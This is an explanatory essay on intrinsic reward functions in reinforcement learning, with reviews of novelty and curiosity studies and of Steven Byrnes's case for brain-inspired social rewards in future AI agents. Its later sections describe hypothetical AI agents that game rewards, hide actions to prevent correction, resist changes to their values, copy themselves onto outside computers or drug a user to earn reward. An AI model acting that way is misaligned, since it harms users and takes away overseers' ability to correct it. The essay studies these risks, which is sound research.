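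### Aspirations that are too high or keep rising

Dubey and colleagues made food harder to find by using a 13 × 13 grid and moving the agent to a random place after each meal. The agent earned 103 when rewarded by comparison alone and 130 when rewarded by comparison combined with expectation. In a simpler version, where the agent always returned to the start after a meal, the comparison agent developed an aversion to food. It sometimes took three steps to reach the food from the adjacent square instead of one, because eating sent it back to the start, which it had learned to value very low after repeated disappointment.

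They reproduced this in the row of four places by raising the aspiration to 0.6, when the best level was 0.2. An aspiration of 0.6 is equivalent to starting the agent with the expectation that it will earn a total of 60 from every place, but even the best policy can earn only about 33. The agent therefore keeps leaving good actions it knows for ones that haven't yet disappointed it. The aversion appeared by step 60 and was gone by step 100.

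Comparison also fails to help when the options are nearly alike. In one test, agents repeatedly chose among ten options with noisy rewards. The best option averaged 1, and the others averaged between 0.87 and 0.97. Over 5,000 choices, the ordinary agent earned 4,792 and the comparison agent 4,786. There was little to gain, since choosing at random would earn about 4,640. With an aspiration of 3.5, the comparison agent got a subjective reward of about −2.5 per choice. If subjective reward stands for happiness, as Dubey and colleagues tentatively assume, the comparison agent was miserable without earning more than the ordinary agent.

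A more serious limit of a fixed aspiration for a continual learner is that the incentive to explore eventually wears off, because starting values matter less as experience accumulates. The incentive lasted through the changing grid because each empty visit lowered a value of 90 by only 0.09, but it could run out over a lifetime much longer than 5,000 steps.

An aspiration that keeps rising doesn't have this problem. In another test with ten options, the average reward of each one drifted at random on every step. The best strategy in the search started with an aspiration of 1.5 and raised it by 0.005 per step. It earned 34,609, compared with 32,220 for the ordinary agent and 30,880 for a fixed aspiration. If we add the current aspiration to every value, each option's value rises by 0.005 per step, but only the chosen one is corrected towards its actual reward. An option ignored for 200 steps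 therefore gains a bonus of about 1, much like the bonus for neglected actions in Sutton and Barto's maze experiment. As the aspiration rises, the agent's subjective rewards get steadily lower.

### An agent that infers its own pain

In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) added a fourth term to this reward. Their agent treats pain as a hidden state that it infers from its own happiness f. A negative f counts as a "noxious" observation and anything else as "harmless". After each step, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update b, its probability of being in pain, and learns from the reward f − w₄b.

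They took two models of pain from earlier research. In the normal model, a noxious observation has probability 0.8 when the agent is in pain and 0.1 when it isn't. A run of noxious observations raises b to about 0.75, and a run of harmless ones lowers it to about 0.05. In the chronic model, a noxious observation has probability 0.6 whether or not the agent is in pain, so observations provide no information about its state and b stays near 0.78.

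The agents lived in 7 × 7 grids without poison. The table shows the mean objective reward over 300 lives of 5,000 steps each, with the food moving every 1,250 steps.

| Other parts of the reward | No pain | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective reward only | 1,587 | 3,102 | 4,143 |
| Expectation only | 2,371 | 3,896 | 4,198 |
| Comparison only | 4,171 | 4,173 | 4,178 |
| Expectation and comparison | 4,194 | 4,223 | 4,235 |

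Pain greatly helps agents without a comparison term but barely helps the comparison-only agent. The same was true when the food stayed in one place: pain raised the objective-only agent's score from 1,859 to about 2,270, while the comparison-only agent scored 2,272 without it.

The reason is that pain often acts as an aspiration level. Petrowski and Gašić acknowledge that chronic pain is close to subtracting a constant from the reward. Their best objective-only agent with chronic pain had w₁ = 0.7 and w₄ = 0.9, so it learned from 0.7r − 0.9 × 0.78, or about 0.7(r − 1). This is a comparison reward with an aspiration of 1, the same level that the best comparison-only agent used. The two agents scored 4,143 and 4,171. The aspiration of 1 also explains why the agent's well-being reached zero only at the food, which Petrowski and Gašić liken to the relief an addict gets from a drug.

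Normal pain can be constant too. The objective reward in these grids was never negative, so an objective-only agent with normal pain never observed anything noxious. Its b settled at about 0.054, and with w₁ = 0.1 and w₄ = 1 it learned from 0.1(r − 0.54). Its improvement from 1,587 to 3,102 therefore didn't depend on inferring anything. The pain signal could vary in agents that also had an expectation or comparison term. That variation may explain some of their smaller gains, but the extra weight also gave the search more choices of effective aspiration level.

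### Novelty, surprise, information gain and empowerment

The rewards so far compare food with a standard. Other intrinsic rewards, which the agent computes for itself, don't depend on food at all. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, compared six of them. The four main ones are:

| Intrinsic reward | Formula | Where it leads after long experience |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −log p(s') | To all places about equally often |
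| Surprise | −log P(s' given s, a) | To places where outcomes are random |
| Information gain | KL(old model, updated model) | Nowhere in particular, since it fades to zero |
| Empowerment | Most information an action can carry about the next state | To places with many distinct, predictable options |

Novelty depends on p(s'), the share of past observations in which the agent was in state s'. If a mouse was at the hedge in half of its past observations and at the oak in one in a hundred, the novelty of the hedge is 0.69 and that of the oak is 4.61. Surprise depends on P, the probability of the action's outcome under the agent's model. Information gain measures how much that outcome changes the model.

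Suppose a path leads to a clearing or a thicket with equal probability. After 100 walks along it, the mouse knows the odds well, but each arrival still has a surprise of log 2, or 0.69. The information gain from another walk is only about 0.00005, because that walk barely changes the estimated odds.

Empowerment is log 4, or 1.39, at a junction where four paths lead reliably to four different places. It is zero if all four lead to the same place. It is also zero if the mouse has never tried the paths and its model treats every outcome as equally likely. An agent that seeks empowerment may therefore avoid unfamiliar paths.

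The difference between surprise and information gain matters when the world contains endless noise. An agent rewarded for surprise may never stop watching a television that shows random pictures, because it can never predict the next one. Machine learning researchers call this the noisy TV problem. An agent rewarded for novelty can also get stuck if there are enough different pictures, because each one remains rare. An agent rewarded for information gain eventually stops watching, because there is nothing more to learn.

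### People in a noisy world

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025), Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues tested whether people fall into this trap. Participants moved through a network of 61 images by clicking on one of three discs under each image. Six images formed a path to a reward, and two others led back to the beginning. One disc under the fourth image on the path led to a random image from a set of 50. Under each image in that set, one disc led back and the other two led to another random image from the set.

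Participants had to find a reward five times. They knew there were three rewards, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the experimenters made sure each person would find only one of them. For some this was the 2-franc reward, so they had good reason to keep looking. Others found the 4-franc reward the first time and had nothing better to look for.

The 57 people in the analysis learned to avoid the traps but were drawn to the noisy part. Those who had found 2 francs searched longest, and their searches didn't get shorter over the last four rounds. Some who had found 4 francs also kept exploring the noise. Poor memory doesn't seem to explain this, since 30 of the 57 could later draw the whole path to the reward.

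Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four models to the choices. Three explored for novelty, surprise or information gain, and the fourth explored only because its starting values were optimistic. The novelty model fitted best in every group, and by the fifth round it predicted over 60% of individual choices, against 33% by chance. Its advantage over the fourth model is also relevant to the comparison reward, because a constant aspiration is equivalent to optimistic starting values. The incentive to explore from such values fades, but people kept searching. However, how much they searched did depend on how their reward compared with the best one they knew of, so something like an aspiration may control how strongly novelty attracts them.

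The experiment's design favours a strong pull towards the noise. Of the 58 images without a reward, 50 were in the noisy part, so someone who visited all 58 equally often would spend 86% of the time there. The novelty model also had 27 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe their models more as summaries of the data than as theories of how people think. They compare the noisy part to switching channels or scrolling through social media, where each action brings something different. People might lose interest sooner in a flickering screen they could only watch.

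### Six intrinsic rewards in many worlds

The best intrinsic reward depends on the world and on the purpose of exploring. Gruaz and colleagues generated networks of 100 places joined by corridors and rooms. Some rooms were easy to enter and hard to leave, some had exits to many distant places, and in others actions had partly random results. Besides the four rewards in the table, the researchers tested one that combines surprise with varied actions and another that favours rare places and the bottlenecks leading to them. The agents planned with a learned model of the world and had perfect memory.

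Across 135 kinds of world, agents that sought information gain were generally best at discovering every place and learning an accurate model. Agents that sought novelty were best at visiting all places evenly. Agents that sought surprise were competitive early on but ended up spending much of their time in the random rooms. Novelty-seeking agents didn't, because these rooms were a small part of the world. Agents that sought empowerment explored badly because they stayed with what they knew.

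The ranking of the rewards depended on the layout. Novelty was among the best rewards for discovering places when the places formed a line, with many actions leading back to a trap. It was among the worst when they formed a branching tree, because novelty-seeking agents headed for rarely visited places and missed side branches they hadn't tried. Results from people tested in one layout may therefore not hold in another. An equal mixture of novelty and information gain did nearly as well as the best single reward for all three purposes.

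Gruaz and colleagues also tested how quickly each agent found an ordinary reward. Agents driven by information gain were fastest when the reward was there from the start. When the reward appeared without warning after 2,000 steps, agents driven by novelty were fastest, because they had never stopped visiting every part of the world. This is the closest of their tests to continual learning, although only the reward changed, and only once.

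### When an old place becomes good again

When berries return to a hedge the mouse knows well, a novelty reward helps only if the hedge has become novel again. Some novelty rewards allow this better than others. In random network distillation, a popular method that Sun and colleagues built on, the agent trains one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. The reward is the difference between their outputs, which shrinks to zero in places the agent visits often. It doesn't grow back while the agent is away unless the trained network forgets.

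Novelty based on shares of past observations does recover, but slowly. If the mouse has spent 500 of its first 1,000 trips at the hedge, the hedge's novelty is 0.69. It rises to 1.39 after 1,000 trips elsewhere and to 3 after 9,000. Recovery takes longer the more trips the mouse has already made.

Modirshanechi and colleagues used a version that recovers faster. Their model of human exploration multiplies every place's count by a number κ (kappa) on each step, then adds 1 to the count for the current place. With κ = 0.99, 50 steps at the hedge raise its count from 0 to about 39. After 500 steps elsewhere, the count falls to about 0.3, and the hedge is almost as novel as a place the mouse has never seen. Such a reward suits a world where earlier conditions return, because the mouse regularly checks its old hedges, however old the mouse is.

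However, novelty measures how rarely the mouse visits a place, not how likely the place is to have changed. A novelty reward therefore draws the mouse back to a bare rock as strongly as to a hedge that bears fruit every summer. The reward for each place also keeps changing. Gruaz and colleagues' agents could handle this by recalculating their values from a model after every step, but a simple Q-learner would have to relearn them from experience.

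How often the mouse should check the old hedge depends on how often its world changes. Suppose the mouse gives up c berries to make a check, and on each trip there is a small chance p that the old hedge becomes better than the mouse's current one by g berries per trip. If the mouse checks every n trips, it loses c/n berries per trip to checking and about pgn/2 to noticing changes late. The total loss is lowest at n = √(2c/(pg)). If c and g are both 1, the mouse should check every 20 trips when such changes come once in 200 trips, and every 200 trips when they come once in 20,000. No single value of κ suits both worlds, so either the designer has to know roughly how often things change or the agent has to learn it.

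## Social rewards in the brain and reward design for future AI agents

A mouse with all the rewards described so far would feed itself, react to disappointment and explore, but it wouldn't mind if another mouse starved. People often do care about each other. Steven Byrnes wants to know what in the brain's reward function makes them care, and he calls for a new research field, reward function design, to find out what could do the same for AI. His argument has four premises:

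1. Highly capable AI agents may come to learn by reinforcement throughout their lives.
2. What such an agent wants depends heavily on its reward function.
3. Every reward function known today would make a capable agent of this kind indifferent to people.
4. Human brains show that some reward functions produce care for others, at least sometimes.

If all four are true, someone needs to find a better reward function before anyone builds such agents, and the brain is a sensible place to look for one.

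### How much AI learns by reinforcement

The first premise is a forecast, and in late 2026 it was only partly true. The leading AI systems were language models, trained first to predict human-written text and then by reinforcement on tasks such as programming. Most had fixed weights after release, although a few, such as Cursor Tab, kept learning from users. Language models were already working for long stretches as agents and proving theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades, so very capable AI doesn't seem to require continual reinforcement learning.

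David Silver, who helped create the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's textbook, define reinforcement learning broadly. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they include any learning by trial and error, whether it changes the weights or happens in context. By this definition, an agent that runs its own code, reads the error message and tries again is already doing reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton predict that agents will soon learn mainly from their own experience. Silver's company is trying to build such agents, and according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an account by its investor Sequoia Capital, it trains them by reinforcement with no human data.

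Byrnes (2026) shares the forecast but not the optimism. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he expects artificial superintelligence to lie, cheat and steal whenever that benefits it, unless someone invents new techniques. He doesn't say this of current language models, whose kindness he thinks comes from imitating people. In July 2026 he still thought they got most of their power from imitation rather than reinforcement. A reader of the essay objected that reinforcement makes up a growing share of language models' training, and that agents built on human imitation might keep human-like goals as they become more capable. If the reader is right, the first premise could come true without the rest of the argument applying, because the agents' goals wouldn't come from reward alone.

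### When reward and wanting come apart

A reward function can fail because it rewards the wrong thing, which researchers call reward misspecification or specification gaming. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) gives an example from the racing game Gran Turismo, in which Sony's researchers rewarded their agent for progress around the track. When an opponent was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it and collect the reward without risking a collision, so the researchers added a reward for overtaking. Rewarding only the final goal can slow learning. When OpenAI's researchers rewarded an agent based only on whether it won or lost at the video game Dota 2, it learned about ten times more slowly than with a reward that also counted smaller achievements.

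An agent can also learn to pursue the wrong goal when its reward function is right. This is called goal misgeneralisation. It happens because an agent that plans ahead evaluates each plan using its learned values rather than its reward function, and those values may be badly wrong in new situations.

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, illustrates the gap with people who avoid an addictive drug. Suppose the drug would give a reward of 10, but someone who has never tried it values taking it at −5. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring later effects, four doses would raise that value above zero. But the person never takes the first dose, so the reward never corrects the value. Some people go further and change their own reward function. For example, an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects.

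Avoiding the drug is sensible for the person, but a programmer who had written that reward function would have lost control of the agent. The example is less clearly a case of *mis*generalisation, because value includes later rewards and addiction leads to many bad ones, so −5 may be an accurate estimate. The example still shows that a plan's immediate reward doesn't determine whether an agent chooses it.

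### Values that keep moving

Continual learning makes this gap harder to manage. If an agent stops learning before release, engineers can test the values it will act on. If it keeps learning, each new reward can change those values, so test results may be a poor guide to its behavior a few months later. The agent still judges each plan by its current values and receives the reward only after it has acted. For most plans, correcting the values afterward is good enough, but not if the plan is to copy the agent onto outside computers or rewrite its reward function.

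The agent may also object to having its values changed. In his earlier essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes writes that he wouldn't mind if his taste in ice cream changed, but would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. An agent that understands how rewards change its values could likewise try to protect its current goals by blocking those changes. It could also come to value the reward signal itself or, as designers want, to endorse further corrections.

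Which of these happens depends partly on the order in which the agent learns things. Suppose a child learns that eating candy predicts a reward, and years later learns that activity in some brain cells predicts the same reward. Because candy already predicts it, there is no prediction error left to make the brain activity itself desirable, as in Kamin's blocking experiments. This is why Byrnes doesn't expect every reinforcement learner to want to seize its own reward button, though he thinks some might.

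Designers could stop updating an agent's values once they seem good. But stopping too early leaves the agent with its early mistakes, and stopping too late lets its values fit the reward function so closely that the agent exploits the function's errors. Byrnes has no general solution to this problem, which is the stability–plasticity dilemma applied to an agent's values rather than its knowledge.

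### Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward

Silver and Sutton's proposal is a useful test of the third premise because it comes from two leading researchers and includes a plan for reward. They want each agent to have one long stream of experience, as animals do, so it can pursue goals over months or years. For example, a health assistant could monitor someone's sleep and exercise and adjust its advice as long-term trends emerge.

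Silver and Sutton also want "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. For a cake recipe, the reward would come from someone who has eaten the cake, whereas today it may come from an expert who has only read the recipe. They argue that judging actions in advance limits an agent to strategies that people already appreciate, while rewards based on measured results can favor an idea that no expert would have approved.

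No single measurement captures everything a user wants, so they suggest a reward function that chooses and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. They suggest a neural network for this, but a weighted sum shows the idea:

r = w₁ × (steps walked) + w₂ × (hours slept) + …

The agent learns to maximise r with the current weights w, while a slower process adjusts w to increase the user's satisfaction. In the optimal reward framework, the user's satisfaction is the objective reward and r is the subjective reward, but this system would have to correct r within a single lifetime.

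Byrnes objects that adjusting the weights doesn't help if every setting is dangerous. Suppose the reward is 1 point per thousand recorded steps and 1 point per hour of sleep. A user who walks 8,000 steps and sleeps for 7 hours earns the agent 15 points. If the agent straps the step counter to a paint shaker and records 50,000 steps, it gets 57. The user complains, and the system sets the weight on steps to zero. Now the agent can get 20 points by drugging the user so that they sleep for 20 hours. Adding the user's satisfaction to the sum doesn't solve the problem, because a powerful agent could force the user to report being satisfied.

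Silver and Sutton give a partial reply in their paper, arguing that people can often correct a bad reward step by step, much as they revise the goals they set for each other when someone exploits a loophole. In their example, an agent told to make paperclips would encounter signs of human concern long before it used up the Earth, and those signs would change its reward. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making such a system safe would take an enormous amount of research.

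Byrnes accepts that correction works well today. Engineers train an agent, see what goes wrong, change the reward and try again. He expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding what it is doing. The disagreement is therefore about whether people will notice a bad reward before the agent can stop them from changing it. Byrnes's examples don't prove that every reward in Silver and Sutton's space is dangerous, but Silver and Sutton don't identify one that would be safe for a very capable agent. Byrnes thinks even a good reward function would probably need some trial and error, since people whose innate drives are too strong or too weak often have serious psychological problems.

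A simpler safeguard is to reward only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. This removes much of the agent's incentive to gather power for later. But the agent also loses the ability to pursue distant goals, like the mouse that discounted too steeply to walk to the oak. That ability was the main attraction of endless streams of experience.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

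Byrnes traces the third premise to the fact that most reward functions respond only to an agent's visible behaviour and its results. Suppose an agent gains 1 point by lying and loses 10 if it is caught. If the chance of getting caught is p, the expected reward for lying is 1 − 10p, which is positive whenever p is below 10%. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the threshold to 1%, but the agent still learns to avoid getting caught instead of learning to be honest, because the reward function cannot distinguish an undetected lie from no lie at all.

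Byrnes therefore wants reward functions that also depend on what the agent is thinking. Curiosity rewards already do so in a small way, since information gain depends on the agent's model of the world. He believes human social rewards do so on a much larger scale. For example, someone gets a reward when they realise that a puzzling remark from an hour ago was a compliment, although nothing has happened except that thought.

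Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) divides these social rewards into four kinds. Suppose Alice is thinking about Bob:

| | Bob isn't thinking about Alice | Bob is thinking about Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice sees Bob as a friend | Sympathy: his happiness is rewarding and his suffering is unpleasant | Approval: his good opinion of her is rewarding and his bad opinion is unpleasant |
| Alice sees Bob as an enemy | Schadenfreude: his suffering is rewarding | Provocation: picking a fight with him is rewarding |

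Byrnes would leave the two hostile rewards out of an AI. Sympathy reward makes people want their friends to be happy, including friends who are far away. Approval reward makes them want their friends to think well of them. According to Byrnes's *Social drives 2* (2025), approval reward explains much of people's desire to help, their desire for status and their respect for norms. He also thinks it explains pride. People can get a little approval reward by imagining how they would look to someone they admire, and he guesses that some do this thousands of times a day. This would give them a reason to behave well even when nobody is watching.

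### The spider out of sight

If a negative reward depends on seeing a friend in pain, the agent can avoid it by closing its eyes. Byrnes uses the simpler example of a spider to explain how the brain might prevent this. Evolution could build a detector for a large spider in view, but not one for the belief that a spider is behind the sofa.

Suppose the agent gets a reward of −1 for each step it sees the spider and 0 for each step it doesn't. At first, it values the hidden spider at −0.8 because the two situations seem so alike. But each step near the hidden spider gives a reward of 0, which moves that value toward 0. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring later rewards, the value is about −0.1 after 20 steps, so the agent has learned that it can avoid the penalty by closing its eyes.

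Byrnes suggests that the brain generalises before it computes the reward. A separate predictor learns which thoughts occur when a spider is visible, and the reward function uses the predictor's output. If the predictor gives an 80% probability that a spider is near, the reward is −0.8 whether or not the agent is looking, so the agent keeps avoiding hidden spiders.

The predictor must not learn from the steps when the spider is hidden, or it would make the same mistake. Byrnes proposes that the brain's predictor for other people updates only when a person is present, and keeps working without updating the rest of the time. Turning off plasticity in this predictor at those times would preserve compassion, but the predictor couldn't correct errors about people the brain is only thinking about.

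### What rests on data

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) builds on the division described earlier between the parts of the brain that learn and those that supply primary rewards. Some neuroscience supports that broad picture, and Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls Byrnes's work a remarkable synthesis of the literature.

The social details are conjecture, as Byrnes acknowledges. He suggests that two groups of neurons represent "friend" and "enemy" and inhibit each other. He bases this on two known groups of neurons, one active when an animal is hungry and the other when it is full, which also inhibit each other. Byrnes wrote that, to his knowledge, the social neurons are "not yet known to science". No experiment has directly tested his explanation of how the reward for sympathy works, either. He also revises his ideas often. In June 2026 he added a note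 to *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an earlier essay on social feelings, saying that very little of it was still worth reading.

The fourth premise claims only that people sometimes care about others for those others' sake, so it requires less than this. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), the psychologist Dan Batson draws on 35 years of research to defend that claim against the old view that all kindness is disguised self-interest. He hypothesizes that feeling concern for someone in need creates a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. A reward in the brain doesn't rule this out. If the earlier distinction between reward and wanting is right, reward can train a person to want someone else's welfare without becoming what the person wants.

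It is less clear that care needs a special reward. Beren Millidge, who also worked on Reward Bases, has argued that empathy arises naturally when a learner applies what it knows about its own rewards to others. Byrnes's *Against empathy-by-default* replies that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta, so a learner should soon discover that another person's pain doesn't hurt it.

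An experiment described by USC Dornsife gives Millidge's side some support. Participants who were rewarded when someone else was happy began to care more about that person, and the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. In Byrnes's theory, by contrast, learned desires fade quickly once they stop predicting reward. However, the effect was subtle, and the participants presumably already had whatever social instincts people are born with. An AI that started without those instincts might not respond the same way.

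### What sympathy and approval could go wrong with

Even if Byrnes is right about the brain, copying its social rewards in an AI agent could go badly. Sympathy makes another person's suffering unpleasant to the observer, so it rewards looking away as well as helping. If helping a friend takes ten unpleasant steps and looking away takes none, an agent with only this reward looks away. Byrnes thinks the puzzle is why people ever help. He suggests that approval is part of the answer, because people like to think of themselves as compassionate.

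In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) argues that sympathy alone could lead a very powerful agent to strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, since this would produce a lot of pleasure. He hopes that approval reward would work against this by making the agent take pride in honesty and in respecting what people want.

The agent would also have to care about the right beings. It might care as little about people as most people care about bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Approval may also keep people honest partly because they could get caught. Byrnes says that he imagines getting caught when he is tempted to lie, but an agent far more capable than any human might not expect that to happen. He also notes that people can care how they would look to a cartoon character, who could never catch them. He remains undecided, and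 in a discussion of the December 2025 essay *6 reasons why "alignment is hard" discourse seems alien*, he said he had strong concerns that approval reward wouldn't work in a highly capable AI.

### Other ways to find a reward function

Booth and colleagues found that the best reward function depends on the learner. An AI would learn differently from a person, which is another reason to doubt the brain analogy. Byrnes agrees that nobody should copy human instincts directly, because they developed in human bodies and work in human cultures at human speed. He treats these instincts as a starting point for analysis.

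One of his readers suggested searching for rewards in simulation instead, by letting many agents interact and keeping the rewards that lead to cooperation. This is close to how the optimal reward framework treats evolution. Byrnes thinks such a search would be useful, but only once theory has identified a range of rewards that includes some good ones. He also warns that the results might not carry over to the real world, since agents trained together could learn compassion for other AIs but not for people. Mathewson thinks evolving rewards could work but might take a long time, and people would still have to judge whether the resulting behaviour was good. He would rather learn rewards from large collections of human judgements. Because people disagree with each other and change their own minds from day to day, he wants the learned rewards to keep adapting.

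Another approach is to describe in ordinary language how an agent should behave and have a language model score its actions. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) expects failures of specification to return in future agents because programmers write reward functions in code, not in natural language. That code can call a language model to read the specification, so a stronger objection is that the score then comes from another learned system, which the agent can learn to fool. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a critique of Silver and Sutton, points out that people learn a great deal from each other through language, and a written specification would let an agent's reward draw on some of that knowledge. But if the scoring model's weights are fixed, it will eventually have to score behaviour unlike anything in its training, and if it keeps learning, the agent can shift its standards.
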